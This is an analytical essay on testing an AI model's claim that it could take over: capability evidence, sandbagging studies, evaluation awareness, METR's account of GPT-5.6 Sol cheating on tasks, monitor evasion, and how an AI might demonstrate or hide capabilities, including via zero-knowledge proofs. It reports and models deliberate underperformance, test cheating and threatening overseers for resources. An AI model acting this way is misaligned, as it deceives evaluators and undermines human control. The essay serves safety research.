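A developer may argue that a model can't take over because it lacks a necessary skill. For this argument to work, every realistic route to takeover has to depend on that skill, and the developer's tests have to be ones that would have revealed the skill if the model had it. The model should also fail by a wide margin, since its developer may later give it more computing power or better tools, or continue its training. For example, an argument based on the first version of Mythos Preview's failure at Cooling Tower would have been out of date within weeks, even though the second version had the same name.

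The best evidence that a model can't do something is that it fails at an easier version. A model that can't break into an unprotected network almost certainly can't break into a well-protected one. As models improve, though, they pass the easy tests, and the developer has to rely on failures at harder ones, which are weaker evidence.

The table shows how this affects the company's estimate of the probability that its model is strong, again starting from 5%. The pass rates are invented. The first two rows cover the same easy test, before and after most weak models learn to pass it.

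| Test | Strong models that pass | Weak models that pass | Chance that the model is strong after a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, before most weak models pass | 98% | 10% | 34% | 0.1% |
| Easy, after most weak models pass | 98% | 90% | 5% | 1% |
| Hard | 60% | 2% | 61% | 2% |

Once nearly every model passes the easy test, the company learns almost nothing from a pass. A failure is still reassuring, but only about one model in ten now fails. The hard test is excellent for identifying strong models, but a model that fails it still has a 2% chance of being strong. That chance is low enough to refuse a high offer if humans value a takeover at −5, where the threshold was 12%, but not if they value it at −50, where the threshold was 1.4%.

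Zero Energy could become too easy to be informative. A success is remarkable when only one or two models can solve it. If most new models can solve it a year from now, the company will need a harder test to distinguish a model that could take over from one that is only good at hacking.

Developers publish their judgements of these risks in system cards, the documents that accompany new models. In its card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI rates the model "Critical", the top level in its framework, for cybersecurity and "High" for biological and chemical risks. It is also the first model OpenAI has released to outside users with a "High" rating for AI self-improvement.

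These ratings don't measure the chance of takeover, but they do mean that OpenAI can't defend the release by saying the model lacks dangerous skills, at least in hacking. The case for safety has to rest on safeguards, monitoring and the model's good behaviour. According to the card, in some tests GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. Zvi thinks that monitors that see both its reasoning and its actions could still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape for now, but he doubts that OpenAI's precautions would be enough when it mattered most.

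### From passing the parts to taking over

A model that passed every test so far might still be unable to take over, and one that failed some of them might find a way to do so without the skills it lacked.

Skills can combine in ways that nobody has tested. A model that can't break through a company's approval system might persuade an employee to approve its request. A hacking test with no people in it would miss this, and so would a persuasion test in which success gave the model no access to anything. Several copies of a model may also manage things that one copy can't, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did. But a model might be good at both hacking and persuasion and still be bad at deciding when to use each, and separate tests wouldn't reveal that weakness.

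Live defenders could make an even bigger difference. Suppose a security team has a 5% chance of noticing an intruder in any hour. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted 15.4 hours, and a run of that length would escape notice about 45% of the time. GPT-6 Astra's median run lasted 42.6 hours and would escape notice only 11% of the time, even though both models have a perfect record on the test. A model that knew it had to hide might also work more slowly, which would give the team more time to catch it.

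Carlsmith's main worry about restricting what AIs can do is that an advanced AI might use a strategy that no human could have thought of, or recognised while it was happening. Testers can't write a test for a strategy they can't imagine. Zero Energy partly avoids this problem, because AISI gave the models a goal and left them to find a route. The models found paths that AISI hadn't planned, but they were still searching a small network that people had built, without internet access. A route to takeover might run through a bank or a government office that no tester would think to simulate.

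Testers can test a model on each step of a takeover separately, which at least gives evidence about that step. But the tests have to run in a proxy environment, a safe stand-in for the real situation, and the results may not carry over to the real one. *When AI leaves the lab*, a British government publication, makes a similar point about defensive work, where a high benchmark score doesn't necessarily lead to useful results on real systems.

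Making the tests more realistic is also risky. AISI gave agents internet access in one cyber evaluation because real attackers would have it. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that in a small number of runs, the agents used it to act against real people. AISI paused its most dangerous cyber tests and tightened the controls on internet access before resuming. This was sensible, but testing a model without internet access doesn't show how well it would perform online.

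Developers can't test a model by giving it a real opportunity to take over, because nobody could undo a successful takeover. They will always have to infer from less dangerous tests whether a model could complete the last steps. They might supplement those tests, as Carlsmith also recommends, with predictions based on how a model was trained and what similar models can do. Predictions can cover skills that are too dangerous to test directly, but AISI's forecast for Zero Energy, a test it had designed itself, was wrong.

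### What the company could refute

The model in the example has said only that it could take control. Tests are much more useful against specific claims, so the company should ask the model for some. If the model says it can *always* break into the research network, the company can build a copy of the network and let it try. One failure refutes the claim, provided the model was really trying. If it says it can break in within ten minutes, a few slower runs would be enough. For comparison, the fastest GPT-6.2 Astra run on Zero Energy took 5 hours and 18 minutes.

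A model's claim that it can *sometimes* break in is harder to refute. Even if the company runs the test 300 times and shows that the tested method almost never works, the model might have done better with other tools. If the model is as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra, the company will probably confirm the claim, and it should then stop dismissing the threat on the grounds that hacking is difficult.

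The company can't refute the general claim that some route to takeover exists, because a model that fails tests of five routes might still succeed by a sixth. It also can't confirm by testing that the model would survive a determined response from governments or keep control permanently, because no safe test includes either. In late 2026, the company can therefore learn more about the beginning of a takeover than about the stages that would make it irreversible.

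The company may do better to test its own defences. Suppose that every message the model sends outside the company has to pass through a machine that the model can't alter, and that a person has to approve it. The company can give a copy of the model every tool the original has and hundreds of attempts to get past a realistic simulation of this barrier. If all of them fail, the company has some evidence that the model can't take over from where it is, though it may still be able to do so from somewhere else. This evidence depends on the assumption that the copy was really trying.

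## Tests taken by an AI with a stake in the result

A model may fail a test on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, if it expects a high score to get it shut down. It may instead inflate its result, for example by cheating, if it expects to be given computing power for doing well. The company that received the threat has to allow for both, because its model could have either motive.

### Looking weak and looking strong

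Suppose the company tested the model's hacking skills in March and would have delayed its release if it had done too well. The model completed two of ten tasks. In September it asks for computing power and says it could take control, so the company repeats the test, and the model completes nine. If nobody retrained it or gave it better tools in between, it probably either held back in March or cheated in September, but the company can't tell which from the scores alone.

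The model might even have reason to look strong on one test and weak on another in the same week. It would have more bargaining power if it seemed able to wreck the company's research, but if it seemed good at copying itself, the company would start searching for hidden copies.

Evaluators need to know what the model thinks they will do with the result. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a test in which the model answers harmless data-analysis questions, but its instructions claim that they measure a dangerous skill, the ability to falsify research. The instructions also say that the model has answered ten correctly so far, that any model that gets more than ten right will have its capacity for sabotage removed, and that it must do badly on the next question to stay in use. This gives the model a reason to answer wrongly only if it believes the instructions. A deliberately wrong answer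 would show that the model is inclined to sandbag, though not that it has done so on any other evaluation.

Any model can sandbag by deliberately scoring below its ability, but it can inflate its score only if the test has a flaw or somebody helps it. A low score therefore always leaves some doubt about the model's ability, even on a well-guarded test where a high score would be hard to fake.

### Why even an aligned AI might hide its strength

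*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, by Aydin Mohseni, includes a game about sandbagging. Humans can't observe whether the AI is highly capable or whether it is aligned. A highly capable AI can show its ability in an evaluation or hide it, which reduces its payoff by ζ. The evaluation catches a hiding AI with probability η. Humans then either halt the AI, which leaves it with nothing, or let it continue, which is worth V to it.

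If humans halt every AI that they know to be highly capable, showing its ability gets the AI nothing. Hiding is worth (1 − η)V − ζ on average, so the AI hides whenever

ζ < (1 − η)V.

Suppose continuing is worth 100 to the AI. If the evaluation catches half of all hiding AIs, the AI will hide as long as the drawbacks of hiding amount to less than 50. If the evaluation catches 90%, it will still hide if they amount to less than 10. Detection deters it so little because humans would have halted it even if it had been honest.

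The result assumes that humans would prefer to halt a highly capable AI if they knew only that it was highly capable. For example, suppose letting an aligned AI continue is worth 20 to them, letting a misaligned AI continue is worth −100, and 30% of highly capable AIs are misaligned. The average value of letting the AI continue is then −16, so halting it is better.

It also assumes that highly capable AIs are not too common. Otherwise humans would stop trusting low scores, and hiding wouldn't save the AI. If M is the value to humans of letting an ordinary AI continue, and L is their average loss from letting a highly capable one continue, the proportion of highly capable AIs can be at most

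M / (M + (1 − η)L).

With M at 10, L at 16 and a 50% chance of detection, this limit is about 56%. If a misaligned AI would cause humans a loss of 1,000 instead of 100, L rises to 286 and the limit falls to 6.5%. Above the limit, Mohseni finds no equilibrium in which each side follows a fixed strategy, so the result gives no prediction for that range.

When the conditions hold, aligned AIs hide their abilities too. They also value continuing to exist, and if they care about people, they have a further reason to hide because they expect to do people good. Mohseni concludes that hiding isn't evidence of misalignment. This conclusion depends on an aligned AI being willing to deceive the people it cares about. If its training had given it a strong aversion to deception, that aversion might outweigh what it could gain by hiding. It would then show its ability, and an AI caught hiding would be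 more likely to be misaligned.

Mohseni advises against basing the decision to halt an AI only on its capability. This might help if, for example, the company lets a highly capable AI continue when it passes a separate alignment check. If V is 100, the chance of detection is 50% and hiding reduces the payoff by 10, the AI can expect 40 from hiding. An aligned AI with a 90% chance of passing the check can expect 90 from showing its ability, so it does, while a misaligned AI with a 20% chance can expect only 20 and still hides. But the AI also has a stake in the alignment check, and a misaligned AI with a better than 40% chance of passing it by deception would show its ability, then continue if it passed.

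So a poor score doesn't refute a takeover threat. In the earlier example, failing an easy test cut the chance that the company's model was strong from 5% to about 0.1%, because almost every strong model passed. But if four-fifths of the strong models that could pass had failed on purpose, a failure would have cut the chance only to 4.5%. A poor score from before the model's release is especially suspect, because the model may have thought that looking dangerous would stop the release. A failure after the threat is better evidence of weakness, as long as the model still thinks that looking strong will get it what it wants.

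### Trying to catch a model that holds back

Van der Weij and colleagues gave an early demonstration of sandbagging. According to *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026), they showed that leading models could do badly on tests of dangerous capabilities while keeping their general performance, and that the people controlling a model could also shape its scores. The researchers had told the models to underperform, so the results don't show that models would do so without being told.

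AISI later tested whether a skilled team could catch models sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest in which one team trained five models and another had to work out which were sandbagging. Two of the models underperformed unless their input contained a hidden password, which the researchers could use to check that the models still had the ability. The other three did not sandbag, but two of them had harmless quirks that might look suspicious, such as switching languages while reasoning.

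In the first phase, the detectors had 160 person-hours but could not train the models. They judged only one of the five correctly. They suspected all three honest models and concluded that only Cedar was fit to deploy, though it was sandbagging on a wide range of tasks. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They judged two correctly, catching Cedar and clearing one honest model, but lost confidence in their earlier, correct suspicion of the other sandbagger.

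Reading the models' answers didn't help much, because the sandbaggers had learned to make the same sort of mistakes as a weaker model. Probes of the models' activations worked better, correctly flagging one sandbagger on many tasks, but the harmless quirks also triggered them. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) reports that probes have had similar problems elsewhere, varying from model to model and generalising poorly from one kind of deception to another.

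Taylor and colleagues warn that one team of detectors and ten models, including those from a practice round, are too few to estimate a detection rate. The false alarms still matter to the company, because if it treats every weak model with odd habits as a strong one hiding its abilities, it will make concessions to AIs that couldn't have taken over.

Psychologists can catch people who fake an impairment by looking for scores worse than chance. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) explains that a person who really can't answer a multiple-choice test will score about as well as someone guessing. On 100 questions with two options each, a guesser would get 35 or fewer right only about 0.2% of the time, so a person who scores that low almost certainly knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. But when the researchers told small language models to underperform, the models favoured answers in certain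 positions instead of avoiding the correct ones. That pattern is also a clue, though *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* cautions that a sophisticated model could imitate a weak model's pattern of answers as well as its score.

Developers also look for sandbagging in what models write while they reason. Zvi's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Anthropic's account of using another model to grade a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests. As Zvi describes it, Anthropic thinks a sandbagging model might not mention it every time but would probably mention it at least sometimes. Zvi expects this to stop being true exactly when it matters most.

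OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra suggests he has a point. When OpenAI pushed Astra to evade its monitors, it could sandbag without detection. It was also less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write anything incriminating in its reasoning. These tests measured what Astra could do under instruction, and OpenAI found it less likely than Sol to break security and safety restrictions overall. But a record of good behaviour is little reassurance to a company whose model has just threatened it.

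### Training that recovers hidden ability

A company doesn't have to prove that its model is sandbagging if it can make the model stop. In AISI's contest, training on a single correct demonstration of a test question restored the full performance of both sandbagging models. The training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been. That ambiguity matters less if the company mainly wants to know what its model can do.

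The demonstration had to come from the test on which the models were sandbagging. Training them on tasks where they weren't sandbagging did not restore the hidden ability.

The type of training also matters, because reinforcement learning strengthens the approaches that a model tries and is rewarded for. If the model never tries the successful approach, training can't strengthen it. In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) trained models to underperform on biosecurity and AI research tasks, then tried to recover the hidden abilities with reinforcement learning. On one set of coding tasks, the original model passed about 65% of test cases. A version trained heavily to underperform passed about 20% when it saw signs of a safety evaluation, and reinforcement learning barely changed this. Reinforcement learning did recover the hidden ability in a version with less of that training.

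Training on correct examples worked again. Even the resistant coding model regained its full ability after about 100 steps, although the examples came from a much smaller model. This is encouraging for a company that suspects its most capable model, since it may have no stronger model to produce the examples.

Jang and colleagues also detected their sandbaggers. A monitor that saw only final outputs could reliably distinguish the sandbaggers from models that were actually less capable. Adding moderate random noise to a sandbagger's parameters sometimes improved its performance, which is suspicious because noise normally makes a model worse. The researchers call the results encouraging but expected, because their models reasoned openly about underperforming and had learned to do it through narrow training that was easy to disrupt.

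A model that sandbagged for its own reasons might be harder to detect or retrain, but there is little sign so far that models do this consistently. When Jang and colleagues gave leading models enough information about their training, some reasoned explicitly about holding back. They did so more often when they found the information in their environment than when it was in their instructions, but they mostly lacked the tendency to act on such plans.

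The bigger problem for a takeover is that nobody can write a correct example of keeping control permanently. The company's engineers can write one of breaking into a server, and might use it to recover a skill that the model was hiding at that step.

### Recognising a test

A model has to recognise tests to behave differently in them, though it could underperform everywhere without recognising them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured how well 12 models could recognise tests. They showed the models records of 413 evaluation runs and 333 real uses, and asked several questions about whether each came from a test.

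The score is the chance that the model rates a random test as more test-like than a random piece of real use, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest model tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than the same company's older ones. GPT-6 Astra is newer than any of these models, so current models may well score higher still.

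Under standard statistical assumptions, a model that scores 0.89 at telling tests from real tasks could spot about two-thirds of tests while mistaking one real task in ten for a test. That is accurate enough to make disguised tests unreliable, but a model that sandbagged whenever it suspected a test would sometimes do real tasks badly too.

Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, not how often they think about it unprompted or act on it. Models' written reasoning gives some idea of how often they think about it unprompted, but the rates vary widely. In earlier work that Li and colleagues cite, the rate at which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 20% to 80% over its training. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of the answers from each of six openly available models on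 one set of prompts. A model can also recognise a test without saying so, so the true rates of awareness could be higher.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes "metagaming", which is reasoning about how a task will be graded, rewarded or monitored, from "oversight gaming", which is acting on that reasoning in a way that undermines what the result is supposed to mean. OpenAI acknowledges that observing no failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable, partly because the model may recognise when it is being evaluated.

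If the company openly tests its model after a threat, the model needs no special skill to know it is being tested. Evaluation awareness matters more when the company checks the result by giving the model similar tasks disguised as ordinary work.

### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

The clearest example of how far cheating can inflate a result comes from June 2026, when METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same basic software. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

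METR's estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these runs. The hours in the table measure how long the tasks would take people, not how long the model ran, as eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
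| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range |

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a model attempts ten tasks that each take a person 12 hours. It solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the testers discard those runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. These rules put its 50% horizon below, near and above 12 hours, respectively.

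METR usually counts cheating as failure. This may underestimate a model, because the model might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on honestly if it hadn't found a shortcut. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the result of 11.3 hours put GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos.

Counting cheating as success treats finding the answer as equivalent to doing the work. This method gave a horizon of nearly seven working weeks, far longer than METR's tasks could reliably measure. Discarding the runs in which the model cheated left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval extended to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Discarding them could also bias the estimate if the model cheated mostly on tasks it would otherwise have failed.

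METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that the model's software and research skills were not far beyond those of other leading models.

Nothing in METR's account suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol was trying to impress anyone it was bargaining with, but a model that was trying to look strong could exploit similar flaws. The highest estimate here is about 24 times the lowest, so a company that counted successes without reading the transcripts might greatly overestimate the model's capabilities.

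Cheating can also be evidence of a relevant skill. A model that steals the answers to a programming test has shown that it can get around restrictions people set for it, which a takeover would require, even though it hasn't shown that it can program. The company should therefore score such a run as a failure at programming and look separately at what the model had to do to cheat. Exploiting a careless mistake in a test demonstrates much less skill than breaking through a barrier that engineers had tried to secure.

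### Getting more honest results

Tasks the model has never seen are a good defence against inflated scores, because it can't have memorised the answers. Evaluators can also keep the scoring software on a separate machine and confirm a success by checking its effects. For example, if the task is to obtain a password that exists only on a protected server, the model can't pass by writing a convincing report.

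Preventing sandbagging is harder, because the model must not recognise the task as a test. The company can disguise a programming problem as ordinary work, but it can hardly do the same with an order to seize control of a network. It might do better to compare test results with the model's real work. A model that finds subtle security flaws on the job but misses obvious ones in a test is probably sandbagging. To avoid this mismatch, the model would have to work badly on the job too, which would make the company more likely to replace it.

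The company also has a stake in the result, and outside evaluators can help with this problem. Before a release, the company may welcome a low score on a dangerous skill, and during a negotiation its managers may prefer to believe that the model is bluffing. An independent organisation has less reason to accept a convenient answer, but its independence can be limited. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its post. METR says that this review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on non-public information.

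Outside testing also doesn't change the model's motives if the company will use the result in the same way. Outsiders may also have too little time or access. AISI's detection team ran out of time before it could train all five models, and later analysis suggested that training the second sandbagger on the right test would probably have exposed it. METR says that checking whether models are learning to evade a developer's monitoring requires deep access to the developer's internal systems, which a traditional evaluation before release doesn't provide. It found GPT-5.6 Sol's obvious misbehaviour somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had noticed and reported it. If future models misbehaved much less, METR would worry more that they had learned to hide it.

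The company could reward the model for trying its best. In the example based on Mohseni's game, hiding was worth 40 to a highly capable AI. If the company would still halt the AI after a high score, the reward would have to be worth more than 40 to the AI, and the AI would have to believe the promise. But rewarding high scores also gives weak models a reason to cheat. Rewarding a model for accurately predicting its own score wouldn't prevent sandbagging, because the model can deliberately get three answers right and predict three.

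A company can predict a model's abilities from its training data, the computing power used to train it and the abilities of similar models. This avoids some of these difficulties, because the model can't change the prediction by failing a test. The company should suspect sandbagging if the model scores far below the prediction, and cheating if it scores far above. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about four and a half doublings, or about 16 months of progress at the doubling time of 3.6 months that The Information reported. The higher figure would therefore have been very surprising for one new model.

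Smaller deceptions would be much harder to spot this way. If a prediction could easily be wrong by a factor of two, a model could hide almost half its time horizon without standing out. AISI did not foresee that any model would solve Zero Energy in 2026, which suggests that predictions about a specific skill can be off by more than that. The predictions also rest on the scores of earlier models. If those models were sandbagging too, the trend would be too low, and a new model that held back by a similar amount would look normal.

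## Demonstrations and what they give away

So far the company has chosen the tasks, but the model could also volunteer a demonstration, such as leaving a harmless file on a server it has no permission to use. Unlike an unsupported claim, a demonstration can be informative, because few weak models could put the file there. Suppose every strong model could do it, but only one in fifty weak models could. If the company thought there was a 5% chance that its model was strong, finding the file should raise that to about 72%.

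A model that volunteers a demonstration has an incentive to look strong, so the company has to worry about cheating but not about sandbagging. However, the model also decides what to show, and it may show nothing.

### If proof were free

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that when sellers know how good their product is and can prove it to buyers, their silence can be as informative as proof. The same argument applies to an AI that knows how strong it is.

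Suppose an AI's chance of taking over is 60%, 40%, 20% or 5%, and the company considers these four equally likely. The AI can prove its true chance without using any resources, and it can't fake a proof. The company gives the AI concessions worth one point for every percentage point in the company's estimate of that chance.

If no AI proved its strength, the company would estimate a 31% chance for each. The 60% type is stronger than that estimate, so it proves its strength. A silent AI must then be one of the other three types, whose average is about 22%. This gives the 40% type a reason to prove its strength too, which cuts the estimate for silent AIs to 12.5%. That is too low for the 20% type, so it also proves its strength. Only the 5% type gains nothing from proof, so the company can be sure that any silent AI is the weakest type.

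If this worked in practice, the company could respond to the request for computing power by asking for a demonstration, and treat a refusal as an admission of weakness. But the argument fails if an AI loses too much by proving its strength. Suppose it loses 16 points, perhaps because the company might retrain any AI that proved itself dangerous. The 60% and 40% types still prove their strength. The 20% type would gain only 7.5 points by distinguishing itself from the 5% type, so it stays silent. If the loss is 40 points, no AI offers proof, and the company is back to estimating 31% for every AI.

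The company also has to be sure that a strong AI could prove its strength. No demonstration short of a takeover can prove a 60% chance of taking over, and a strong AI may have nothing convincing that it can safely show. If only half of strong AIs could prove their strength, and all of those did, silence would cut the chance that the company's model is strong from 5% to about 2.6%. Humans who valued a takeover at −50 should make the high offer whenever that chance is above 1.4%, so even they couldn't safely ignore a silent model.

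### Powers that disappear when shown

The main drawback of a demonstration is that it can destroy the power it demonstrates, as when engineers close a security hole that the model has shown them.

Armed forces have the same problem with what *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) calls clandestine capabilities. A method of jamming missiles, unlike a new tank, may stop working once the enemy learns about it. A state that only claims to have such a method probably won't be believed, and a state that proves it helps the enemy find a countermeasure. In the 1960s the United States was very good at tracking Soviet missile submarines and kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make them quieter. The Soviets did so after a spy ring eventually told them, and the United States needed years to recover some of its lost ability to track them.

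States do sometimes reveal such capabilities. *Conceal or Reveal?* (Green and Long, 2020) finds that they are more likely to do so when they could duplicate the capability and when the adversary might not manage to counter it. Two cases from the earlier article illustrate this. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed a programme called CANOPY WING in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet military command. The Soviets could have fixed the weaknesses it exploited fairly easily, so the Americans kept the programme secret. In 1983, however, they published intercepted Soviet air defence conversations to show that Moscow was lying about how it had shot down a Korean airliner. The ability to intercept those conversations was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

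If an AI has only one route to takeover, its position is like that of CANOPY WING, because showing the capability makes it useless. Suppose its plan depends on a security hole that has a 70% chance of still being open when the AI needs it. If the AI shows the company the hole, that chance falls to zero. An AI that knows three such holes and needs only one has a 97% chance that at least one stays open, assuming the holes are independent. It can show the company one of them and still have a 91% chance that at least one of the others stays open.

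This assumes that the holes are unrelated. If all three come from the same kind of programming mistake, engineers who see one will search for the others. How quickly the company can respond also matters. It can change a password in a minute, but it would struggle to find a hundred hidden copies of the model, so a model with that many could reveal one without losing much.

A model willing to reveal one hole often has others, but a weak model may reveal a hole as a bluff because the hole isn't enough for a takeover and the model has no better use for it. Suppose the company initially puts the chance that the model is strong at 5%. If half of strong models and a tenth of weak ones would reveal a hole, the demonstration raises that chance to about 21%. Once the company has closed the hole, it should estimate the model's chances of a takeover again.

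The abilities an AI can reveal with little risk of losing them also tend to be the least informative. Writing persuasive messages and breaking into ordinary networks are hard to take away from a model, but many models can do them. An AI has the most reason to hide unique advantages that might decide a takeover but that others could easily block once they knew about them.

The case for revealing secret capabilities is also weaker for an AI than for a state. *Conceal or Reveal?* qualifies the usual view that states have little incentive to signal clandestine capabilities, but its argument concerns long peacetime rivalries, in which a reputation for strength can be useful for decades. A model facing early replacement has less to gain from such a reputation.

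One way around the problem is to show the effect and hide the method. Holmes (2020), reviewing Green and Long's work in *Article Review 145*, says that a state could reveal that it can hit ships at a certain distance without revealing how its missile works. The United States apparently did something similar with stealth aircraft in the 1980s, letting the Soviets learn that the technology worked while feeding them false information about how. The file on the server is a demonstration of this kind, though the company's logs might reveal how it got there.

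Such a display can also make the AI look stronger than it is. Holmes recalls that Soviet warships carried their missiles, guns and antennae on deck, where they looked formidable, while American ships with better weapons hid them inside the hull. A model could similarly impress managers by taking over the screens in a meeting room, which might require only one weak password.

### Proving a flaw without revealing it

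A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic method for convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing the evidence. It seems ideal for an AI that wants the company to believe a security hole exists but not to close it.

*Cheesecloth* (Cuéllar, Harris and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that produces such proofs for flaws in real software. Both sides have the same public program, but the person who found the flaw (the prover) also has a secret input that triggers it, such as a malformed image file. The system turns the program into a very large set of logical conditions that can all hold only if some input makes the program misbehave in a specified way within a certain number of steps. The two sides then exchange a long series of encrypted messages, which convinces the other side that the prover knows such an input.

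Cuéllar and colleagues tested Cheesecloth on old versions of three programs whose flaws were already public. The flaw in OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic, was Heartbleed, a bug that let strangers read passwords from a server's memory. The table shows how the resources needed grew with the size of the task.

| Program | Low-level instructions | Steps run | Time to prove | Data exchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
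| GRIT (converts images) | 3,000 | 5,000 | 3 min 40 s | 845 MB |
| FFmpeg (processes video) | 24,000 | 79,000 | 1 h 22 min | 19 GB |
| OpenSSL (encrypts traffic) | 340,000 | 1.3 million | 36 h 45 min | 460 GB |

These proofs still reveal some information. In the OpenSSL case, the other side learned which program was faulty and that it leaked private data. It also learned a limit on the number of steps involved and something about the types of instruction used, but not which function contained the mistake. The researchers had to do some of the work by hand, including marking which data in OpenSSL's code counted as secret.

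The technique has improved quickly. Galois, the company that developed Cheesecloth, gives times from March 2024 of about 90 seconds for GRIT, 10 minutes for FFmpeg and 7 hours 45 minutes for OpenSSL in *Advancing the State of the Art in Zero Knowledge Proofs*. The US military's research agency, DARPA (2021), describes another team that proved it could open a smart lock without its key and without revealing how. A desktop computer could check the team's proofs in 23 to 256 seconds. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) explains how someone could prove that a series of transactions would drain money from a blockchain program without revealing the transactions.

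Even at the 2024 speed, a proof about one second of ordinary computing, or roughly a billion steps, would take about eight months. Newer systems can handle much larger computations, and in March 2026 researchers at Google and elsewhere used one to prove something that nobody else knew. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues, 2026) reports that a future quantum computer could break the cryptography that protects most cryptocurrencies with fewer resources than earlier methods required. The researchers published a proof of how few resources their method needed but withheld the design. *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) explains that this let others verify the claim without showing criminals how to carry out the attack. The proof covered a simulation of a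 quantum circuit with up to 17 million operations on 9,024 random inputs.

Two things then went wrong, and both matter to a company that might accept such a proof from its AI.

Within weeks, the security firm Trail of Bits forged a better result. Its *We beat Google’s zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026) describes how it exploited mistakes in the program Google had used to check its circuits. The forged proof was for a circuit that supposedly used none of the most resource-intensive type of operation but really used about 6 million, and Google's original software accepted it. Google fixed the mistakes, and its own scientific claims still stood. Trail of Bits concludes that zero-knowledge proofs move trust from scientific experts to programming languages, compilers and cryptographers, without eliminating it.

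Flaws in the proof software can also make such a proof misleading. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) points out that if software mistranslates a program for the proof system, the result can be a valid proof about a program that nobody wrote. It also mentions that a bug in the underlying proof software allowed a forged withdrawal in September 2026, which cost the payment system Payy about $1.9 million. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) reports 14 previously unknown flaws in proof systems already in use, all of which the maintainers have since fixed. A model that is very good at finding software flaws might find one in the proof system more easily than in the company's defences. Forging a proof this way would still take considerable skill, but it wouldn't show that the model had the skill it claimed.

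The Google team's secret also didn't last, as Craig Gidney, one of the researchers, had expected. *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) recounts that a researcher in France published similarly efficient circuits about two months later, having worked out the main idea from the team's earlier papers. Gidney thinks that announcing a secret solution attracts people to the problem, and that knowing a solution exists can make it much easier to find. Announcing one also reveals whom to coerce for the secret. He now thinks the team should have published the solution.

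These problems are worse for an AI than for Google. The AI's earlier work for the company may contain clues, as the Google team's papers did, and engineers who know that a particular program has a hole can search that program first. The proof hides the secret only from people who can't look inside the prover's computer, and the AI runs on the company's machines. An AI could use such a proof to keep a method secret for a few days during a negotiation, but probably not for much longer.

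The bigger problem for the company is that the other side has to agree in advance on a program and on exactly what counts as failure. "This program leaks a password" is precise enough, but nobody can write a program that tests whether an AI would keep control of a country. A proof about a simulated company network is possible in principle, but it would apply only to the simulation. In the earlier example of five independent steps with a 70% chance each, being certain of the first step raises the chance of completing all five only from 17% to 24%.

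### A referee who reports only the verdict

The AI could show its evidence to a trusted third party, such as METR or AISI, instead of using cryptography. The third party would tell the company only whether the claim was true. A human referee could examine evidence that no proof system can handle, such as messages from an accomplice or a plan involving several organisations.

But the referee could hardly keep such a secret. If METR learned of a vulnerability that might let an AI take over, most people would want it to tell the company at once, and its staff would probably agree. The AI can predict this, so it may show the referee only what it can do without. To reassure the AI, the referee would have to promise to keep the secret even though doing so would leave everyone else in danger.

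A verdict without details is also hard to act on. Green and Long describe US war games in which most players lack clearance for the secret weapons. The organisers ask them to trust that these weapons exist and will work, which one participant compared to "magic pixie dust". This leaves commanders badly prepared to include the weapons in their plans. A company told only that "the claim is true" wouldn't know which servers to protect, and it might shut down everything the AI could access. The AI would then lose its advantage even though the referee had kept its secret.

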